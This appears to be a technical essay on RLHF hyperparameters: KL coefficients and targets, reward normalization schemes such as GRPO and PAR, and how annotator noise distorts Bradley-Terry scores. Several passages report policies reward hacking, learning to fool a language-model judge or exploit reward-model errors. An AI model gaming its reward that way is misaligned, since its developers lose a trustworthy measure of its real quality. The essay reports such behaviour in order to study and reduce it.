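| *SuperHF* | 0.2 | Average reward late in training |
| *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* | 0.3 | Performance on two explanation tasks |
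| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | 0.02 and 0.03 | Minimal search, judged by a separate "gold" reward model |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 0.1 (1.5-billion-parameter model, AlpacaFarm) | Grid search |

The largest KL coefficient in the table is 30 times the smallest. The developers' reward models may have had very different scales, so this doesn't show that some developers wanted 30 times as much regularization as others. The unit of the reward can have a large effect on the coefficient. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) uses KL coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, and gives as the reason the large values of its reward, a negative mean squared error.

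The best beta also depends on the reward model when everything else stays the same. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lowering beta sharply reduced overall performance with the smaller model but improved it with the larger one. The paper attributes this to the robustness of larger reward models, whose errors are harder for the policy to exploit. That is plausible, but a difference in reward scale could also produce part of the pattern. If the larger model's reward gaps were smaller, the same beta would keep the policy closer to the reference. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence would separate the two explanations.

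The best beta also depends on the evaluation. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, the lowest beta gave the best result, probably because the reward models were also trained on GPT-4's preferences. The same low beta hurt performance on grade-school mathematics.

Some developers now set beta to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples with rule-based rewards. Their results suggest that removing the penalty is safer with a rule than with a learned judge. On grade-school mathematics with a rule-based reward, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. When a language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 55.5% with the penalty but only 1.9% without it, because it had learned to fool the judge. With preference-trained reward models on AlpacaFarm,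 the penalty raised the win rate at all three model sizes tested, including from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest.

### Choosing a divergence instead of a coefficient

Wu and colleagues chose beta to reach a certain range of KL divergence, and there is a good reason to treat the divergence as the real setting. Let s stand for 1 / (beta · t). The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(s · u(x, y)), and

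d KL / ds = s · (variance of u under the optimal policy).

The divergence keeps rising with s as long as the policy still produces responses with different utilities, so each divergence the policy can reach corresponds to exactly one value of s and one optimal policy. A developer who targets a given divergence therefore gets the same optimal policy at any labelling temperature.

In the example with a 75% preference, a divergence of 0.37 nats means that the policy gives summary A 90% of the time. The developer gets this divergence with a beta of 0.5 on the original labels and 0.25 on the noisier ones. Keeping beta at 0.5 with the noisier labels would give a divergence of only 0.13 nats.

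Ziegler and colleagues came to targets through a practical problem. Models trained with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted beta after each step:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

new beta = beta · (1 + 0.1 · error).

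If the policy has moved too far, beta rises and pulls it back. Each step changes beta by at most 2%, so doubling it takes 35 steps, and correcting a reward scale that is wrong by a factor of ten takes about 115. The style runs lasted about 2,000 batches, which is ample time if the rule acts once per batch. One test with simulated labels used a target of 8 nats and five seeds.

Differences in scale are unlikely to explain all of the variation in KL divergence between seeds, because Ziegler and colleagues had already rescaled every reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses. For small changes to the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the reward scale, so a 15% larger scale gives a divergence about 32% larger. The rest of the variation presumably comes from training runs that stop at different distances from their optimum.

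Comparing algorithms at the same divergence is also fairer than comparing them at the same beta, where they could easily look different only because one moves further from the starting model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies beta to produce a range of policies, then plots each policy's reward against its divergence from the starting model. On summarization and dialogue, the plots for its new algorithm and for PPO were very similar.

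A KL target in nats that suits one setup may not suit another. For the 24-token style continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' work, 8 nats allowed an average of a third of a nat per token, but over a 1,000-token response it would allow less than a hundredth. The improvement possible at a given KL divergence also depends on the reference policy and the mix of prompts.

A KL target has one disadvantage compared with a fixed beta. If the labels are pure noise and the reward model correctly learns gaps close to zero, the policy barely moves under a fixed beta. A controller with a target of 8 nats would keep lowering beta until the policy had moved that far in a meaningless direction. A developer who uses a target should therefore check that the reward model predicts held-out labels better than chance.

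### Equal optima, different policies

The comparisons so far are between optimal policies, which real training runs don't always get close to. At the exact optimum, lowering beta can never lower the expected reward. In *SuperHF*'s runs, the average reward rose from −2.13 at a beta of 0.4 to −1.85 at 0.2, as expected, but then fell to −2.77 at 0.1 and −2.86 at 0. *SuperHF* attributes the drop to unstable training at low coefficients. In that range, the KL penalty apparently helped optimization as well as defining the objective.

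In a reference reset, the developer replaces the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred steps, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / beta), so k stages give the same odds as one stage with a coefficient of beta/k. In the example with a 75% preference, one stage at a beta of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 9. Five stages multiply them by 9⁵, or 59,049, the same as one stage at a beta of 0.1.

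Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence and show that it fails in practice. They fine-tuned models to summarize Reddit posts and used a strong public reward model as the source of the true preferences, so they could measure real improvement. One run used a fixed reference policy and a beta of 0.06, and the other used resets every 200 steps and a beta of 0.3. By step 1,200, when the resets should in theory have caught up, both runs had similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward.

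A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human reference summaries 62.2% of the time with the best fixed beta and 78.1% of the time with resets. Two of the other three models also improved with resets, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and the fourth stayed about the same.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering beta during training without moving the reference. In stage i they used beta/i, which has the same optimum as i stages with resets, provided that the earlier stages converged. This schedule did clearly better than a fixed beta but still worse than resets. According to them, each reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original reference lets it drift away. They also found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses late in each stage, as the gradients shrank.

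The advantage of resets may depend on the task. On AlpacaFarm, resets and an ordinary KL penalty were within a percentage point of each other for the two smaller models, and the ordinary penalty was ahead by 3.6 points for the largest.

Multiplying the scores by a factor is still equivalent to dividing beta by it, and this equivalence is stronger than the one in these results. A schedule or a series of resets leads to the same final optimum as a smaller beta, but by a different route. Multiplying both the scores and beta by the same factor multiplies the objective by that factor for every policy, so the gradient keeps its direction at every step. Adam, the usual optimizer, largely ignores the gradient's overall size, so runs with and without the rescaling should be nearly identical.

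Doubling both the reward scores and beta can still change training where the code contains a fixed number. In a setup like InstructGPT's, it halves the relative weight of the term for pretraining text, unless the code normalizes the advantages. Larger scores also make the gradient more likely to exceed a fixed limit, such as the 1.0 that Ackermann and colleagues use. If the code already divides the scores by their standard deviation, doubling them has no effect, so the developer should not change beta.

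## What does each way of normalizing rewards change?

Normalization affects the fine-tuned model mainly by changing the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Dividing only the scores by a number multiplies the effective KL coefficient by that number. Dividing both the scores and the penalty by it preserves the balance and changes only the size of the updates. Dividing each prompt's scores by a different number gives each prompt its own effective coefficient, and a nonlinear transform such as the sigmoid makes the coefficient depend on the score.

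### The order of operations

Suppose the code divides every score by a fixed number s and then subtracts the penalty. The objective is

expected r/s − beta · KL = (1/s) · (expected r − beta · s · KL),

so the effective coefficient on the raw score is beta · s. If the code subtracts the penalty first and divides the total by s, the objective is (1/s) · (expected r − beta · KL), and the coefficient is still beta.

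Dividing rewards by their standard deviation s effectively multiplies the coefficient beta by s. If s is 2, normalization halves every score gap, which has the same effect as doubling beta. An appendix by Kim and colleagues, who write alpha for beta, mistakenly gives the rescaled coefficient as alpha divided by the standard deviation.

The table shows each procedure applied to the two email summaries (scores 2.3 and 1.2) and the two poems (0.4 and −1.8). Beta is 0.1, the two prompts are equally common, and the reference policy gives both responses to a prompt equally often. The standard deviation of all four scores is then 1.50, or 0.87 after each prompt's mean is subtracted. Within each prompt, it is 0.55 for the summaries and 1.1 for the poems.

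| Procedure | Effective coefficient on the raw score | Summaries, at the start | Poems, at the start | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | beta | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| Divide scores by a fixed s, then subtract the penalty | beta · s | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |
| Subtract the penalty, then whiten the total over the batch | beta | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| Divide scores by a running s, then subtract the penalty | beta · current s | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |
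| Subtract the group mean, divide by the batch's s, penalty in the loss | beta · batch s | 0.087 | 0.087 | Yes |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by the group's s, penalty in the loss (GRPO) | beta · s for that prompt | 0.055 | 0.11 | Yes |

The last two rows assume large groups. These differences matter because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the score gap divided by the coefficient beta. The policy multiplies the odds of the better summary by about 60,000 at a coefficient of 0.10 and by about 1,500 at 0.15.

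### A fixed standard deviation

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a variance of 1, as in the second row of the table. This was particularly important in their runs with online data collection, where they retrained the reward model 19 times during fine-tuning, each time with a new random last layer. Without normalization, each retraining could have changed the scale of the scores and therefore the strength of the regularization. Because the scores were normalized, a beta of 0.1 always meant that a gain of one standard deviation in score offset the penalty for 10 nats of divergence.

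This kind of normalization can also stop the labelling temperature t from affecting the strength of the regularization. Noisier labels shrink the score gaps by a factor of t. If the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, the normalized scores stay the same, and the effective coefficient in units of utility is beta times the standard deviation of the utility u.

The cancellation is exact only if s measures differences between responses to the same prompt. A standard deviation over all the scores also includes the prompts' arbitrary offsets. If we subtract 3 from both summaries' scores and add 10 to both poems' scores, the new scores fit the comparisons equally well, but s rises from 1.50 to 5.35 and the effective coefficient from 0.15 to 0.53. The offsets don't affect the optimal policy by themselves, but through s they make the regularization more than three times as strong. A developer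 can avoid this by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting the prompt's mean score before computing s.

Like a KL target, normalization can also hide a weak reward model, because dividing by the standard deviation scales even small, meaningless differences between rewards up to the usual size.

To compare reward models, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, normalized each model's rewards with a mean and standard deviation that stayed fixed throughout fine-tuning. They computed both from the model's scores for the initial policy's responses to all the training prompts. A normalized score of 2 then means two standard deviations above the initial policy's average, whichever reward model produced it.

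In their setup, the fixed normalization may have changed only the plots. Their training code subtracts the mean reward of each group of four responses and divides by the standard deviation over the batch, which cancels any fixed factor. If the KL penalty was a separate loss term, as is standard for the algorithm they used, training would have been the same without the fixed normalization. If the penalty was part of the reward, the fixed factor did affect the penalty's relative weight.

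### Whitening the reward and penalty together

That algorithm is a variant of one that *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a simpler alternative to PPO. The basic version needs only one response per prompt. For each token, it computes the response's score minus beta times the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards. It then subtracts the mean of these values over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. Because the score and the penalty are divided by the same number, the effective penalty coefficient is still beta.

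Offsets that differ between prompts do less harm when the algorithm whitens the advantages. They inflate the standard deviation, which makes the updates smaller, but they don't change the ratio of reward to penalty. With one response per prompt, though, the algorithm can't subtract the prompt's own mean, so each offset remains as noise. Whitening the advantages also avoids the length effect of whitening each token's reward, because a constant subtracted from every advantage doesn't accumulate over later tokens.

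The ratio between the scores and the KL penalty still depends on the scale of the scores before the two are combined. Hu and colleagues report that the basic version works best on automatically checkable tasks when wrong and right answers earn −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Without a KL penalty, whitening would remove this difference, because doubling 0 and 1 and subtracting 1 gives −1 and 1. When the penalty is part of the reward, doubling the scores halves the effective KL coefficient. That could explain why −1 and 1 work better, in which case lowering beta would work as well.

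In the variant for several responses per prompt, the KL penalty is a separate loss term. The code subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation over the batch, so the effective KL coefficient on the original reward scale is beta times that standard deviation. The same beta in the configuration file therefore has a different effect in the two versions of the algorithm.

### Dividing by each group's standard deviation

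GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each prompt's group, which removes the scale of the score gaps. In a group of four responses, three copies of A and one of B, the advantages are about 0.58 for each A and −1.73 for B, whether A scores 0.01 or 10 logits higher than B. In a group of k responses with one B and the rest A, B's advantage is −√(k − 1).

The effective coefficient also falls as the policy improves. For a prompt with two possible responses, the standard deviation is the score gap times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's probability of A. For the email summaries, the standard deviation is 0.55 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.99, so the effective coefficient falls from 0.055 to 0.011.

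We can work out where this ends. When p is close to 1, the average push on the log odds of A is about (1 − p) · √(k − 1). The standard KL penalty pulls back with a strength of about beta · (1 − p) times the distance that the log odds have moved. The two balance when that distance is

√(k − 1) / beta.

For a group of four and a beta of 0.1, this distance is about 17 nats, whether 75% of annotators agree on a pair or only 51% do. With RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the distance is 11 nats for the 75% pair and 0.4 nats for the 51% pair. The formula also includes the group size, so sampling larger groups weakens the regularization even if beta stays the same.

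GRPO's actual KL term stops the policy sooner. Hu and colleagues point out that its gradient is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalizes a policy for abandoning responses that the reference policy gives. GRPO then ends at a probability of about 97% for the preferred response in both pairs. RLOO with the same KL term ends at 96% for the pair with 75% agreement and 60% for the pair with 51%. GRPO's division gives a near-tie the same effect as a clear preference, whether the near-tie comes from two similar responses or from two different ones with noisy labels.

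#### Is the division a mistake?

Hu and colleagues object to normalizing rewards within each prompt's group of responses. They prove that the resulting advantage is biased, because an extreme score also raises the standard deviation it is divided by. They also argue that the advantage becomes very large when a group's scores are nearly equal, and that the policy learns to beat other responses to the same prompt instead of becoming good overall.

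In the proof, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true advantage. By that definition, dividing by the batch's standard deviation also gives a biased estimate, unless that standard deviation is 1. The important difference is that with a large batch, this method divides every prompt's rewards by nearly the same number, which preserves the relative sizes of the gaps.

No advantage can exceed √(k − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of eight, because the numerator shrinks along with the standard deviation. The second objection is therefore wrong as stated. The problem is instead that tiny differences in reward, which may be errors of the reward model, receive advantages as large as those of real differences.

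The third objection doesn't fit Bradley-Terry rewards well, since they support only comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference comparisons, and found little difference in the final result. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the basic version of REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8 and RLOO 44.6. GRPO's divergence from the reference policy rose much faster, which they interpret as reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the reward model. But a smaller effective coefficient would also let the divergence rise faster. Tuning beta for each algorithm to reach the same divergence would distinguish between the two explanations.

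The differences were larger with automatically checkable rewards. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95% of them but none of the next year's problems on a single attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. On problems that required Python tools, the variant that divides by the batch's standard deviation averaged 24.1% accuracy, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. On the MATH-500 benchmark, GRPO was ahead by a point. These results bear only indirectly on reward models, because a reward of 0 or 1 has a known unit and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct an arbitrary scale. Instead, it gives extra weight to problems the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

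### Statistics that follow the policy

A running or batch standard deviation changes as the policy does, and the effective coefficient changes with it. Suppose the policy eventually gives only the better summary and the better poem. The batch then contains only the scores 2.3 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Dividing by it before subtracting the penalty gives an effective coefficient of 0.095, down from 0.15 at the start. All of the remaining spread comes from the difference between the two prompts, which the comparisons don't determine. If the two better responses had equal scores, the standard deviation would approach zero and the regularization would disappear.

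The coefficient can also rise. If the running statistics cover the whole run and the average score climbs from 0 to 6, the standard deviation includes the climb. If half of the scores are around 0 and half around 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each half, the overall standard deviation is 3.35, more than twice the spread at any one time. A developer who uses running statistics should therefore log beta · s, because beta alone doesn't determine the strength of the regularization.

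### Clipping and min-max scaling

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several normalizations in the same PPO setup. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the model before this fine-tuning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The second column is for the model after one full pass over the data, and the third is for the best checkpoint during that pass.

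| Reward | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Running min-max scaling to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.6% | 72.2% |

The best checkpoints are about equally good under each normalization. The normalizations differ in whether the policy later collapses into text that the reward model scores highly but the judge rejects. A developer who measures win rates during training and stops before any collapse loses little by using raw scores.

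Min-max scaling is a linear transform, so at any moment it differs from standardization only in the offset and the effective coefficient. The range of a reward model's scores is much larger than their standard deviation. For Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, the range was about 15 logits and the standard deviation about 1.9, so dividing by the range instead would make the coefficient about eight times as large. Min-max scaling may therefore succeed because it regularizes more strongly. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also increased the win rate and lowered the reward.

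The effect of clipping depends on the reward's offset as well as its scale. With a ceiling of 5, the reward can rise by 4 logits on a prompt where the initial policy scores 1, but by only 1 logit where it scores 4, even though the two prompts may differ only in their offset. Fixed ceilings still reduced reward hacking in these experiments, and lower ceilings reduced it more. The clipped reward in the table failed, probably because its ceiling is set relative to the running mean and so rises with the scores.

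### Sigmoid transforms

Fu and colleagues recommend using the sigmoid of the centered score, σ(r − r_ref), as the reward, and call this Preference As Reward (PAR). Here r_ref is the score of the reference policy's response to the same prompt. The subtraction cancels the offset, and the sigmoid converts the difference into the predicted probability that annotators prefer the new response to the reference. PAR's zero and unit therefore don't depend on convention, as long as the reward model is calibrated.

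The average PAR reward is the predicted win rate against the reference policy, so it can be higher for one policy while the average score is higher for another. In an earlier example, a policy gained 10 logits on one prompt in ten and lost half a logit on the others. Its average score rose by 0.55, but its average PAR reward was 0.44, below the 0.5 of the unchanged policy. The bound on the reward also limits divergence from the reference. The average reward can rise by at most 0.5, so with a beta of 0.01, no policy more than 50 nats from the reference can score higher than the reference on the objective.

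PAR reached a win rate of 70.8% after one pass and held up over a second pass, while min-max scaling failed. Its best checkpoint was no better than those of the other methods. Some of its stability must come from stronger regularization, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than a quarter. But when Fu and colleagues compared PAR with training on raw scores at a beta of 0.1, the two runs reached similar raw scores and PAR had the higher win rate, so the shape of the curve also seems to help. They also found that predicted preferences tracked the judge's win rate only up to about 80%, or 1.4 logits above the reference. Beyond that, the win rate fell suddenly. The sigmoid flattens in that range, so higher scores add little to the policy's reward.

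Without centering, a sigmoid's output depends heavily on the offset. The sigmoids of the two summaries' scores, 2.3 and 1.2, differ by 0.14. Adding 3 to both scores reduces the difference to 0.01, so the policy gets almost no extra reward for choosing the better summary. In the experiments, centered versions of several S-shaped functions did better than uncentered ones, and one reference response per prompt was enough. Centering the raw score without a curve did much worse than PAR. This is unsurprising because subtracting a constant for each prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

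A nonlinear transform such as σ also makes the reward depend on the scale of the scores in a way that changing beta can't undo. With a linear reward, a developer can double beta to compensate for scores that are twice as large as they should be, but no choice of beta turns σ(2z) into σ(z) for every z. In practice the exact scale may not matter much, since σ(2z) and σ(3z) performed about as well as σ(z).

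*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a related transform by defining the utility of a response as the logarithm of the probability that it is good. Comparisons don't provide that probability, because the scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. But if "good" means better than a chosen reference response, the probability is σ(r − r_ref) and the utility is log σ(r − r_ref). The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · σ(r − r_ref)^(1/beta).

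The two transforms treat bad responses differently. Near any given score, a transform multiplies small reward differences by approximately its slope, so the local coefficient is beta divided by that slope.

| Score relative to the reference | Sigmoid: local coefficient | Log-sigmoid: local coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 22 · beta | 1.05 · beta |
| 0 | 4 · beta | 2 · beta |
| 3 | 22 · beta | 21 · beta |

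The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both add little reward for making a good response even better. The log-sigmoid keeps almost the full incentive to improve a bad response, while the sigmoid removes most of it. Fu and colleagues set the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores, so most responses began on the steep part of the curve. At the same beta, this setup regularizes less than PAR does, which may partly explain why the log-sigmoid's win rate fell from 72.2% to 47.6% by the end of the pass.

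The learning algorithm can cancel some of these transforms. GRPO already removes any shift and positive scaling from each group's rewards, so standardization and min-max scaling have no effect there, as Fu and colleagues note. PAR still has an effect, and they found it slightly better than raw scores late in GRPO training. Online DPO labels the higher-scoring of two newly sampled responses as preferred, so even a nonlinear transform leaves the labels unchanged if it is strictly increasing.

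### Reward variance and learning speed

Even if two reward models lead to the same optimum, the policy may approach it at different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when the reward has low variance under the initial policy, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly, because the objective is nearly flat. Accuracy doesn't determine this variance, so a policy can improve more slowly with a more accurate reward model.

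Reward model A scores three responses 3, 2 and 0, and reward model B scores them 3, 0.1 and 0. Both rank the responses in the same order, so their accuracy is identical. If the initial policy almost always gives the second or third response, it learns to prefer the second 20 times as fast at first under A, because the gap between their scores is 2 under A and 0.1 under B. If the policy usually gives the first or second response, it learns faster under B, where the gap is 2.9 rather than 1. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* concludes more generally that different initial policies call for different reward models.

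Part of the effect of reward variance on learning speed comes from the unit in which rewards are measured. Multiplying all the scores and beta by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but training with Adam stays nearly the same. Offsets that differ between prompts can raise the variance over a whole batch, but they don't speed up learning, because the policy can improve only by shifting probability between responses to the same prompt.

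Normalization helps when the variance is low because the reward gaps are small, but much less when it is low because the policy rarely produces a good response. If the better poem has a probability of one in a thousand, about 94% of groups of 64 samples don't contain it. The scores in those groups are all equal, so the advantages are zero whatever the code divides by.

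## What happens when annotators differ in temperature?

Most developers pool labels from many annotators and fit one set of scores to the pooled labels. If the annotators share one utility but differ in labelling temperature, the scores normally rank the responses correctly but distort the sizes of the gaps. If the annotators' values differ too, the more consistent annotators have more influence on the scores, and a consistent minority can override a noisy majority.

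*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) observes that almost all deployed systems assume a single annotator with a fixed level of noise. It cites three well-known RLHF projects that made this assumption even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

### The same values with different noise

Suppose all annotators share one utility, but half have a temperature of 1/3 and half a temperature of 3. If Δ is the utility gap between A and B, the pooled preference is

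P(A preferred to B) = ½ · σ(3Δ) + ½ · σ(Δ/3).

| Utility gap | Careful half chooses A | Noisy half chooses A | Pooled | Pooled gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 50.8% | 54.1% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 58.3% | 76.8% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| 6 | 100% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

The average of two logistic curves with different slopes is not a logistic curve. Suppose half the annotators are careful, with a temperature of 1/3, and half are noisy, with a temperature of 3. In a Bradley-Terry model, tripling the utility gap triples the logits, but raising the gap from 1 to 3 raises this pool's logits only from 1.19 to 1.86. For very small gaps, the pooled logits rise by 5/3 per unit of utility, which is the average of 1/t over the two groups. At large gaps, the careful half almost never errs, so widening the gap further changes almost only the noisy half's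 choices, and the slope falls towards 1/3. The pool therefore behaves like one annotator with a temperature of 0.6 on close pairs and nearly 3 on lopsided ones.

The order of the responses stays the same because each group's curve rises with the utility gap and passes through 50% at zero, so the average curve does too. The fitted scores also keep this order if both groups label every kind of pair. A model with a separate score for each response ranks the responses by their average probability of winning a comparison, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Borda score from voting theory. When the groups share a utility, the better response always has the higher Borda score.

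If different annotators label different pairs, the fitted scores can even rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The noisy half of the annotators compares only A with C, and the careful half compares only B with C. The fitted scores then put A 0.33 logits above C and B 1.5 logits above C, so B ranks above A. Assigning annotators to pairs at random prevents this.

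Collecting more labels doesn't remove the distortion of the gaps. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single model with Boltzmann noise can represent a mixture of such models. Suppose three responses have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The pooled gap is 1.19 logits between neighbours and 1.58 between the best and the worst, but in a Bradley-Terry model the second gap must be twice the first. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts neighbours 0.96 logits apart. It predicts that annotators prefer the better of two neighbours 72% of the time (the true figure is 77%) and the best response over the worst 87% of the time (the true figure is 83%).

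Pooling flattens large gaps, which can mislead fine-tuning. Suppose one policy gains 1 unit of utility on each of two prompts, while another gains 3 units on the first prompt and nothing on the second. The second policy gains more utility in total, but if the pooled scores match the table, it gains only 1.86 logits while the first gains 2.39. Rescaling the scores or changing beta can't correct this, because either one changes the weight of both gains by the same factor.

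### Consistency as voting weight

Now suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A by one unit of utility at a temperature of 2, and 40% prefer B by one unit at a temperature of 1/3. A's share of the choices is

0.6 · σ(0.5) + 0.4 · σ(−3) = 0.6 · 62.2% + 0.4 · 4.7% = 39%.

B wins most of the comparisons even though most people prefer A. B's fitted score is 0.44 logits higher than A's, so at a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy's odds of B over A are about 80 times the reference policy's.

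Every label counts equally, but a noisy annotator often picks the response they like less. In this example, 38% of the noisy majority's labels go to B, while 5% of the consistent minority's go to A. An annotator's influence on the pooled preference is the distance between their choice probability and 50%. That distance is 12 percentage points for each majority annotator and 45 for each minority annotator, so one consistent annotator has as much influence as 3.7 noisy ones. The noisy group would need to make up 79% of the annotators for its preference to win.

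This influence has a ceiling of 50 points, which an annotator reaches by always choosing the same response. If everyone is close to the ceiling, the pooled preference is nearly a headcount. If everyone's preferences are weak relative to their noise, each person's influence is roughly proportional to u/t, so halving a person's temperature has the same effect as doubling the strength of their preference.

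Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model doesn't help. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators would choose A only 34% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that training on majority-vote labels ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win (the Copeland rule). But these are majorities of labels, and here noise makes most labels go against A.

#### When is the extra weight fair?

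Consistent annotators may deserve more weight if they know more. If pharmacists reliably prefer answer B about a drug interaction and laypeople lean weakly towards A, the pharmacists' consistency probably reflects knowledge that the laypeople would defer to. The extra weight also makes sense if the minority feels more strongly. Suppose both groups have a temperature of 2, but the majority prefers A by one unit and the minority prefers B by six. The labels are the same as before, but B now gives more total utility (0.4 · 6 against 0.6 · 1).

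The weight is much harder to defend if the consistency comes from habit. Experienced annotators may have learned to choose the shorter response every time, or to check only for copied text, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected of some labellers. Time pressure is another poor reason to reduce someone's influence. If the majority hurry because the pay per item is low, the noise in their labels doesn't measure how much they know or care. Any of these causes could produce the same labels, so the developer has to find out how the annotators worked.

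### What annotator identities add

If the dataset records who made each label, a shared utility makes it possible to compare temperatures. Annotator k's log odds of choosing A are

(u(x, A) − u(x, B)) / t_k.

When two annotators judge the same pair, dividing one's log odds by the other's cancels the utility gap and leaves the inverse ratio of their temperatures. The careful and hurried annotators from the first section have log odds of 2 and 0.5 on the two email summaries, so the hurried annotator's temperature is four times the careful annotator's. This gives only the ratio, so the developer still has to set one temperature by convention.

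Annotators' temperatures can be compared even if they don't all label the same pairs, as long as a chain of shared pairs connects them and the utility gaps on those pairs aren't zero. Shared pairs also let us test the assumption that annotators have the same utilities, because if they do, the ratio between two annotators' log odds should be the same on every pair.

Without annotator identities, a pooled preference of 76.8% could come from the two equal groups in the table or from annotators who all have a temperature of 0.84. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a broader result by Qin and colleagues that a finite set of pairwise comparisons from varied annotators doesn't identify the distribution of their preferences.

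If each annotator has a separate utility, we can no longer infer their temperatures from knowing who gave each label. The log odds become (u_k(x, A) − u_k(x, B)) / t_k, so each annotator's utility has its own arbitrary scale. An annotator with strong preferences can produce the same data as one with weaker preferences who labels more carefully. Asking the same question again doesn't distinguish the two, because how often annotators contradict themselves depends on the same ratio.

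We can still learn something about annotators' tastes from their labels. Suppose we fit weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity to one annotator's choices, and weights of 1 and 0.5 to another's. They may have the same tastes and different noise, or the second may care half as much about both. If the second annotator's weight on brevity were −0.5, the two annotators' tastes would have to differ, because a temperature is always positive and can't reverse a preference.

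### Estimating noise when values are shared

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each annotator a reliability η between 0 and 1. With s for the scores, the annotator's choice probability is

P(A preferred to B) = η · σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η) · σ(s_B − s_A).

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. η has a different effect from temperature. An annotator with η = 0.9 chooses the better response at most 90% of the time, however large the reward gap, while one with a high temperature becomes reliable once the gap is large enough.

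Crowd-BT has an ambiguity of its own. Replacing every η with 1 − η and negating every score gives the same probabilities, so the developer can't tell from the labels whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong, and has to assume that most do better than chance. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model performs badly when reliability varies. For sparse data, they suggested adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by a perfect annotator. Each real item then has at least one win and one loss, which keeps the scores finite.

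Other methods estimate a precision for each annotator, which multiplies the score gap as 1/t does. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several methods that fit scores and precisions together and give noisy annotators less weight. This weighting follows from the likelihood, because dividing the utility gap by t puts a factor of 1/t in each label's gradient with respect to the gap. At a gap of zero, the gradient from a label by the careful email annotator (temperature 0.5) is therefore four times as large as from one by the hurried annotator (temperature 2). The resulting scores still have an arbitrary scale, which the paper normalizes for evaluation. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds prior distributions to a model with explicit rater quality and derives closed-form updates, so fitting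 needs no inner search.

#### Why a noisier annotator can be more useful

If the temperatures are known in advance, the utility has a definite unit. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a learner's estimate then converges to the true reward weights if all the temperatures are positive and finite. They also found that asking a noisier annotator is often more informative, because the annotator's occasional mistakes show that the gap between two responses is small, while a perfect annotator reveals only which response is better.

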